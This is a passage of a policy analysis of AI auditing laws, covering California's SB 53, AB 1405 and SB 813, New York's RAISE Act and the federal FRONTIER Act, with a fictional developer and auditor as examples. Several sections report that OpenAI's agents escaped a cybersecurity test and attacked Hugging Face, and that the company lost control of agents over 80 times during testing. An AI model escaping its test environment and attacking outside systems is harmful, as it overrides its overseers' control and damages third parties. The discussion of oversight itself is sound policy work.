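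SB 53 relies on developers to describe their own work. They must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. Large developers must also describe the role of any outside evaluators, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). If Tarn, the fictional developer, used no outside evaluators, it could comply by saying so.

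The law also sets no standard for the framework. Developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services recurring reports on the risks of using their models internally, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Officials receive regular information from Tarn, but no independent party has to check it first.

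New York's law relies on similar disclosures but adds an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office is to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. It has no record yet because the law takes effect in January 2027. A permanent staff could learn to spot contradictions between a company's reports that a prosecutor with many other cases might miss. But if the office mostly reads what Tarn sends it, it will have less evidence than an auditor with a right to see the logs.

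### The first alleged breach of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation of a violation, Fortune (2026) reported. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. When a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

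OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to its safety report on the model, where it had explained that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, Fortune reported. OpenAI had thus clarified its own promise in the document that accompanied the release, which a stricter reading could have delayed.

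An auditor might have challenged OpenAI's interpretation, or accepted it, as auditors in the EU often accepted a platform's own definition of compliance. Either way, a yearly audit would probably have come after the release. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is not known to have brought a case over the accusation.

### An attack the law didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 10, a California emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead.

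The narrower definition of an incident is a likely reason. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's Legislature first passed covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that that definition could include events that hadn't yet caused harm. The attack might well have qualified, but New York later moved its law closer to California's.

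Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener believes Newsom should have accepted his original bill. But an audit under SB 1047 wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack, because the auditor would have had to examine the test environment before July and recognize its weakness. A compliance audit like the one in the July version of SB 53 would have been less likely to find that weakness, since it would have covered only what OpenAI had promised in its own protocols.

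### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued the company on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

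The investigation has already produced information that an audit might have revealed earlier. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the Attorney General's office said OpenAI still hadn't answered its "detailed questions".

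These are only the state's allegations. OpenAI says that it has cooperated constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. But if the state is right, regulators can obtain important facts by subpoena and still not get a complete account. This subpoena also came two months after the attack, too late to prevent it.

The penalties may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with monitoring and secure testing (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but could be far higher if it counted every consumer OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money, because it could delay new releases.

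Cases like this also require technical staff. In 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office has since been building what he calls an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program. These investigators could make a missing or misleading disclosure riskier for a developer, but they can't examine every company each year.

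### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

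Pell, the fictional auditor, would have to register before checking whether Tarn followed its framework under SB 53. It might also have to register before doing the audit that Illinois requires. "State law" presumably means California law, but if Tarn published the same framework in both states, Pell would be examining the same controls.

To register, Pell must list its certifications, the California laws it audits against and the standards it applies, and explain any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Registration isn't an endorsement, and the agency doesn't have to test Pell's skill first, but the law requires the people on an audit to collectively have the necessary expertise. The Illinois act requires only that the firm have experience employing or contracting with such people.

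AB 1405 also goes further than Illinois on independence. Pell can't audit a system it materially helped design, or take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't assign anyone who worked for Tarn in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Its staff can't look for a job at Tarn while they work on the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends, because legislators removed a 12-month ban from an earlier version. An auditor who hopes to work for Tarn may therefore still be reluctant to offend it.

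Tarn can still choose Pell and pay it a reasonable fee, because the fee by itself doesn't make Pell dependent. Other forms of support are harder to classify. The research organization METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says that OpenAI provided the credits free and that METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The credits made an expensive investigation possible, but an auditor that needs such help next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

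Pell must report its results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies where appropriate. It must also disclose anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in its access. If Tarn withheld four months of logs, Pell would have to disclose that. Pell must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which makes it easier for an investigator to reconstruct a careless audit.

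The weakness is that the report goes to Tarn, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Tarn could pay for an audit and withhold an unfavorable report, as some New York City employers reportedly did with their bias audits.

Members of the public and Pell's employees can report misconduct, and the law protects the employees from retaliation. The agency can then investigate and remove Pell from the register, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants answer mainly to the state accounting board, and they can satisfy the law's independence and reporting requirements by following their profession's rules. Both arrangements put more pressure on auditors than the Illinois act does. But they depend largely on complaints, and the people best placed to complain about a lenient audit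 are employees of the auditor or of the company that benefited.

Running the register could also be expensive for such a small industry. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 firms registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000, which would be easy for a large accounting firm but perhaps too much for a small specialist.

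### Approved verifiers and protection from lawsuits

SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organization (IVO) by showing the agency its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable methods. Mondaq notes that each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and any funding that could affect its independence.

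BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that legislators should first decide where independent verification was necessary. It also worried that people would come to expect a state-approved verifier even where another safeguard worked better. That expectation could pressure developers even without a legal duty, especially if customers or insurers began asking for an IVO's report.

The law gives developers one legal reason to hire a verifier. If somebody sues Tarn over harm from its model, Tarn's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq considers the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version that offered more, including a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models. Stronger protection would have encouraged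 more audits, but it would also have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient verifier.

The weaker clause probably can't replace a duty. In the earlier example, a full audit cost Tarn $3 million. Suppose Tarn sees a 1% chance of facing a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million if it lost, and an audit would reduce its chance of losing from 50% to 40%. The expected saving is:

1% × 10% × $500 million = $500,000

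Tarn would save money by skipping the audit unless the potential loss exceeded $3 billion or the audit brought other benefits. The audit could improve safety and so reduce the chance of harm, and Mondaq advises investors to ask questions when a company has no audit record. But an audit can also hurt Tarn in court. If Pell reported missing signatures and somebody later stole the model weights, the victims could argue that Tarn had known about the weakness.

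Liability is also least reliable for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so once possible damages exceed that amount, extra harm no longer adds to its expected loss. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener deliberately left liability for harm out of the bill.

The incentive could work better alongside the Illinois duty, because SB 813 directs the agency to let companies reuse audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements. If Tarn already had to pay Pell for an Illinois audit, the possible legal benefit might justify the extra cost of meeting California's conditions.

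### The governor's order

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 and complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. AB 1405 had given the agency until January 2029 for the register. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins then, so auditors should have about a year to register before the ban takes effect.

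The order also directed officials to convene experts and recommend stronger laws by November 16. One idea was to make frontier developers "embed a designated independent verification organization onsite in their labs" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). Others were to have an IVO verify developers' frameworks and risk reports, and to require an emergency shutoff for frontier models. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

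Verifiers who worked inside Tarn all year would greatly reduce its control over timing. Tarn couldn't limit their view to January through June, and they might notice a skipped weapons test before the release instead of a year later. But they would spend every day with the people they were supposed to judge, and could become friendly with them much sooner than Gujarat's visiting auditors could with a plant's staff.

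Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. The four experts included Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would go well beyond the audit that legislators dropped from SB 53, which would have judged developers only against their own promises. Neither Random Lengths News nor CalMatters lists onsite verifiers among the recommendations.

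The experts also want California to license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. The federal FRONTIER bill takes the same approach. They suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own. At a State Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Assignment would ease that pressure, as it apparently did in Gujarat, though METR would still need the laboratories' cooperation.

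Two other proposals would address problems with SB 53. One would give developers 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident. The other would extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill in 2025. Contractors can be useful witnesses because they may work on a company's tests without depending on the company for a long career.

Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but didn't endorse every proposal. Its response came from Tino Cuéllar, now its chief global affairs officer. He was one of the experts named in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, which the governor's office published after the SB 1047 veto.

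None of the recommendations is law. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and any bill will need the support of a new governor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but he didn't mention audits in the statement CalMatters quoted.

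## The FRONTIER Act: a federal bill for annual audits and licensed verifiers

When California's experts proposed licensing auditors in November 2026, Congress already had a bill that would license them nationally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the bill on July 23.

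Much of the bill's audit clause matches the Illinois act almost word for word, including the weak rule on timing. The bill differs mainly in enforcement. Its fines grow with each day of a violation, courts can order a company to comply, and a federal official can demand extra assessments of the largest developers.

### Two tiers of audited companies

As in Illinois, the audit duties apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The outside checks a company needs depend on its revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including its affiliates' revenue and spending.

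| | Illinois act | Federal bill, large developers | Federal bill, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Above $500 million in the preceding year | Above $50 million over 36 months | Above $5 billion over 36 months |
| AI spending | No test | At least $1 billion over 36 months | At least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit and ongoing assessment by an IVO |
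| Subject | Compliance with Section 10, mainly the developer's own framework | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The same, and whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Deadline for finishing | None | None | The IVO reports at least every six months |
| Publication | 30 days after receiving the report | 30 days after receiving the report | 30 days after receiving each report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
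| Court order to comply | No express provision | Yes | Yes |

Because the thresholds are three-year totals, a company can reach the upper tier with average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, earns $2 billion a year and spends $4 billion a year on AI. Its three-year totals are $6 billion and $12 billion, so it needs both an auditor and an IVO.

The spending test means the federal bill would cover different companies from the Illinois law. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year but spends billions on research would need only a federal audit, while a company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $900 million on AI in three years would need only an Illinois one. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends the spending test as a way to spare smaller companies. Officials could raise the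 thresholds by rule but couldn't lower them, so only Congress could extend the audit duty to developers who learned to train dangerous models for less than $1 billion.

### A yearly audit without a due date

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. A large developer would have to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" within a year of the bill becoming law and "annually thereafter". Tarn could therefore argue, as in Illinois, that it complies by signing a contract with its fictional auditor, Pell, however long the audit takes.

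Illinois would have a slightly better answer than the federal government, because its act penalizes failing to have an audit performed and the federal bill has no equivalent penalty. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says developers must "undergo" an annual audit. This supports the stricter reading, but a court would give the summary less weight than the bill's text. The bill doesn't require a due date, but the Under Secretary may write rules on procedures for the required reports and could perhaps use that power to set one.

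Several other clauses are stronger than their Illinois counterparts. Pell would have an express right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. Tarn would still send officials a summary of the risks of using its models internally every three months. It could adopt a different schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed, whereas it is unclear whether Illinois could veto such a change.

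The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. This would make it harder for Tarn to pass its audits by promising little. If the rules required a weapons test before each release, Tarn couldn't avoid the test by deleting it from its framework. How much this helps depends on how specific the rules are, and officials would have only 180 days to write them.

However, a large developer's auditor needs no license and faces no fine under the bill for careless work. As in Illinois, the developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement to keep operating, but the bill doesn't require the audit to be finished first.

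### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and Tarn had to hire an auditor by March 1, 2028. If Tarn hired nobody until March 1, 2029, and a court counted one continuing violation, the maximum penalty would be:

365 days × $1 million = $365 million

This fine equals 7.3% of the $5 billion revenue threshold. Since that threshold covers three years, the fine would be about 22% of an average year's revenue for a company that had just reached it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be 0.73%. If Tarn also failed to hire an IVO for a year, the maximum fine would double to $730 million.

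In the earlier example, a full audit cost Tarn $3 million and its chance of paying a penalty was 9%. At the maximum rate, the expected fine for a year's delay would be about $32.9 million, compared with $90,000 for a first missed audit in Illinois. A court could impose much less than the maximum, but even at $100,000 a day the expected fine would be about $3.3 million, so Tarn would lose money by skipping the audit.

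The US Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which could set a deadline for Tarn to hire an auditor. State attorneys general who sign up to receive developers' reports could also sue. A federal lawsuit would take priority over a state one about the same violation, so a lenient federal settlement might end a stricter state case.

None of this solves the problem of a late report. The bill imposes large penalties for hiring no auditor, but it may impose none for a slow audit. As long as Tarn hired Pell on time, it could claim that no violation had started and that it owed nothing.

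### Ongoing assessment by an IVO

Unlike the auditor, the IVO must judge whether Tarn's framework, governance, monitoring and corrections achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

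If Pell were licensed as Tarn's IVO, it could therefore criticize a framework that Tarn had followed perfectly. But the standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. Suppose Pell estimates that a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The model passes if Pell expects annual benefits of $5 billion and fails if Pell expects $500 million. Pell would have little data for estimating either the loss or the benefits, and the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count.

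The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Tarn could still argue with Pell over a draft, but if Pell missed the six-month limit, it would break the law and could lose its license. The developer therefore has much less control over timing than it does under the yearly audit.

If Tarn receives a report on March 1, it must tell Pell by March 15 what it has done or will do about the recommendations. Pell has another week to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate, and Tarn must send that opinion to the Under Secretary by March 31. If Pell later decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must file a new report within seven days.

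Tarn could meet all these deadlines and still reject every recommendation. The Under Secretary would learn from Pell's opinion that the safeguards were inadequate, but the bill doesn't clearly authorize the Under Secretary to order a correction. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the phrase appears in a passage about overseeing IVOs, so it is unclear whether such rules could bind developers.

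The IVO's rights to evidence are also slightly weaker than the sponsors suggest. In their summary, they promise access "at any time", but the bill requires "timely access upon request". Tarn could take two weeks to produce its logs and argue that this was timely. But Pell must describe any material limit on its access, and Tarn's security rules must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

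The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check an earlier finding. The extra assessment could work like the repeat checks in Gujarat, especially if a second IVO did it. The bill doesn't require a second IVO, so Pell might check its own work.

Tarn still selects its IVO, and the bill doesn't limit how long it can keep the same one. Tarn could also replace Pell after a critical report, as X replaced its auditor in Europe. Replacing Pell would help Tarn less under the bill, because the Under Secretary would already have the report and could order someone to validate it. But Pell would still have a financial reason to avoid criticizing Tarn, a large client.

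### How an IVO could lose its license

Licensing gives federal officials power over Pell that Illinois officials lack. The Under Secretary can license Pell only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan for assessing developers is adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if they find that the plan was materially misleading, that technology has made Pell's methods obsolete, or that Pell seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence, or failed to carry out its duties under the bill.

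Pell can also lose its license if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards. It has a defense if it can show that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure occurred because Tarn didn't make the correction.

Suppose Pell warns in June that Tarn's monitoring misses most attempts to misuse a model for hacking, and recommends a specific fix. Tarn does nothing, and criminals use the model in a major attack in October. Pell keeps its license if the fix would have been adequate. If Pell had recommended only more staff training, or if Tarn had made the fix and it had failed, Pell could lose the license.

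This defense gives Pell a financial reason to report faults, much as paying for accuracy did for Gujarat's auditors. But the check on Pell's accuracy is weaker, because a flaw in an AI model may stay hidden for years. Pell could also protect itself by listing every conceivable flaw and recommending the most expensive remedy for each, which would make its reports less useful.

Revocation is mandatory once the Under Secretary makes the necessary finding, but making that finding could be difficult if Pell had several clients. The bill requires each client to have a licensed IVO and sets no grace period for finding a new one. Officials could face the same problem the PCAOB did with China's main audit firms.

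The license matters more because an IVO faces few other penalties. The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly making false statements in its reports, but the fines in that section apply to developers. Victims of a catastrophe couldn't sue an IVO over its assessment unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, since one large lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm. But the same rule would protect a careless IVO whose client's model caused a disaster.

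### Imminent risk and emergency orders

If Pell determines that Tarn's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk because its safeguards are inadequate, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The deadline starts only when Pell makes that determination, so the bill doesn't limit how long an IVO can take to decide. An IVO could be at least as cautious about making it as the EU's platform auditors are in their conclusions, because it might lead to the shutdown of its client's main product.

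The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. Tarn would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. Tarn would have ten days after receiving the order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

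This power is much stronger than anything in the Illinois act, but it doesn't directly enforce the audit duty. The Secretary couldn't suspend Tarn's model just because an audit report was late. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

How soon the Secretary can act on an IVO's warning depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already only a chance of future harm. An official could argue that a model with a known and dangerous weakness poses a "present" risk even if nobody has threatened an attack, which would let the Secretary act fairly early. Tarn would reply that "imminent" must add something to "catastrophic risk", in which case the Secretary might have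 to wait until an attack was close.

### What officials could read

The redaction rules for the yearly audit conflict. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the audit report with the developer's redactions. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The published audit report appears to count as a publication, so the Under Secretary would probably receive the unredacted version. Tarn could argue that the specific clause on audit reports takes priority over the general one. The Attorney General, who would have to bring any lawsuit, has no express right to the unredacted report.

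The bill also lets developers redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that Illinois doesn't list. Some secrecy is sensible, because a precise description of a safeguard can help an attacker avoid it. But an audit of a safety framework is largely about risk-prevention mechanisms, so Tarn could use this ground to black out most of the report and leave the public with only its own high-level summary.

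The rules for the IVO's reports are better. The Under Secretary receives them directly from the IVO, and both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand the full report and the materials behind it. The IVO must keep those materials for at least five years. If an official thinks Tarn has redacted too much of the public version, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days of a request. Reporters and researchers couldn't obtain the full report through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts it.

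### A possible shortage of verifiers

The duty to hire an IVO wouldn't begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". The licensing rules are due within 180 days, but the first license has no deadline, and if no organization qualified, the duty would never begin. Suppose the bill became law on March 1, 2027, and the first IVO got its license on December 1. Tarn would have until December 1, 2028, to hire one, and might not receive its first report until June 2029.

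The one-year clock could also start too early. It would start for every very large developer once a single IVO had a license, even if that IVO had room for only one client. If five developers needed an IVO and only that one existed, four couldn't comply. The Attorney General would probably not sue them, but officials would be under pressure to license weaker applicants.

Strict licensing conditions make a shortage more likely. An applicant must be independent of the AI industry, but nearly all of its IVO fees would come from AI companies, and most people with the right skills have worked for those companies. The bill eases the problem by letting an IVO subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for the result. For example, an accounting firm could hold the license and hire a group such as METR to test the models.

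The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to new entrants and threats to their independence. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, perhaps before any developer had to hire an IVO. Congress would get an early warning of a shortage of IVOs, but the office could only recommend changes.

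### Private verifiers or government inspectors

Supporters of the IVO model think that private organizations can adapt faster than written rules. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the model, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods while the government holds them all to one standard. King, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law.

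Competition improves verification only if developers compete to hire the most rigorous IVO, and Gujarat's audit market suggests that they may not. The threat of losing a license gives IVOs a reason to be rigorous, but only if officials find out about bad assessments.

Fathom has an interest in the bill's success, so its criticism deserves some weight. It asked for the government to have more tools to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without such tools, Tarn could reject Pell's recommendations every six months until the danger became an emergency.

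OpenAI supports the requirement for independent assessment but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The support means more than its endorsement of the Illinois act, because an IVO would judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and not just whether the company kept its promises. But OpenAI would choose the IVO, and the bill as introduced would relieve the company of separate state audits.

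Others want the government to do more of the work itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Under her plan, high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The expiry of a charter would be an automatic consequence, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, though AI could change a great deal in the ten years between renewals.

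The case for government inspectors is fairly strong by Stein and colleagues' criteria for public involvement in high-risk industries. Inspectors wouldn't depend on Tarn for their next contract, but they could still lack technical skills or come under political pressure. The Commerce Department, which would license IVOs and issue emergency orders, already faces questions about its treatment of a leading AI company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Private verifiers would provide evidence from outside the department, but the department would decide whether they kept their licenses.

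### What would happen to state audit laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits of catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names the Illinois act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets.

The word "new" could be disputed, since a state could argue that a duty it enacted before the federal law isn't new, while a developer could cite the ban on enforcing such laws and the sponsors' summary. The ban on state laws also has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply immediately. If the bill passed on March 1, 2027, Illinois could lose its audit duty ten months before it took effect. Developers would have until March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a federal auditor, so they might have neither state nor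 federal duties in these areas for up to a year.

States would keep some powers. They could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, probably including the consumer-protection law in California's suit against OpenAI. California's register of auditors might also survive, since it mainly imposes duties on auditors. The Illinois Attorney General could enforce the federal audit duty after signing up for federal reports.

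The dispute began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but argued that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

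H.R. 9925 overrides fewer kinds of law than the draft, but the override never expires. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had objected in June even to a three-year freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, argued in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said that inconsistent state rules are particularly costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That objection is weak against state audit duties for frontier developers, since Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Large developers could still reasonably object to paying for several overlapping audits.

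### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the House could vote in December on a package that included the bill. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which convenes on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

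Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. It would make the federal rules a minimum by letting states keep more protective laws. It would also expand independent verification and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would address Fathom's main criticism. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Politico also reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

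Under a federal minimum, it would be unclear whether the Illinois act is "more protective". The Illinois act's auditor checks more duties, and the act covers some companies that the federal bill leaves out, but its penalties are far smaller and it has no IVOs. If a court compared the laws clause by clause, Tarn might need audits under both, unless Illinois accepted the federal audit as equivalent.

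Representative Ted Lieu, a fellow Democrat who joins the party's House leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill to Trahan's on AI testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal minimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He already has a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems slowed or shut down. Its fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximums. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. The FRONTIER Act has no such exception and counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

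Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster under current rules, and neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. A bill without Republican support would therefore have little chance of becoming law, so Trahan has a reason to keep negotiating with Obernolte over preemption.

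## Proposed ways to take timing and choice of auditor from the developer

Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer would still pick its own verifier, and its yearly audit would still have no due date. Researchers and policy groups have proposed rules that would leave developers less control. Other industries have long used some of these rules, while others are untried. Nearly all would make audits slower, more expensive or harder to staff.

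### A due date for the report

The simplest proposal is to set a date by which the developer must publish the report, like the due dates for American company accounts and Gujarat's pollution audits. Suppose Illinois required Tarn, the fictional developer, to publish by June 30 a report on the whole previous calendar year. That would determine when the audit must end and which months it covers.

A deadline could push an auditor to rush a new and difficult audit. A legislature could allow extensions, as the SEC does, and make them longer in the first few years. The deadline also needs a penalty that officials will use, since many plants in Gujarat filed nothing despite the threat of closure.

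### Audits that follow changes

Even a report delivered on time goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine each part of a company about as often as it changes. Governance, security and safety culture change slowly, so auditors could review them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, new release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the settings of a model that customers are using.

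Suppose Tarn passes its audit in March and loosens the filter that blocks hacking requests in May. Pell's finding about the filter was accurate, but it no longer describes Tarn's product. Under this proposal, Pell would list the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If any of them changed, the conclusion would automatically be suspended until Pell reviewed the change. Similarly, a certified aviation organization must apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

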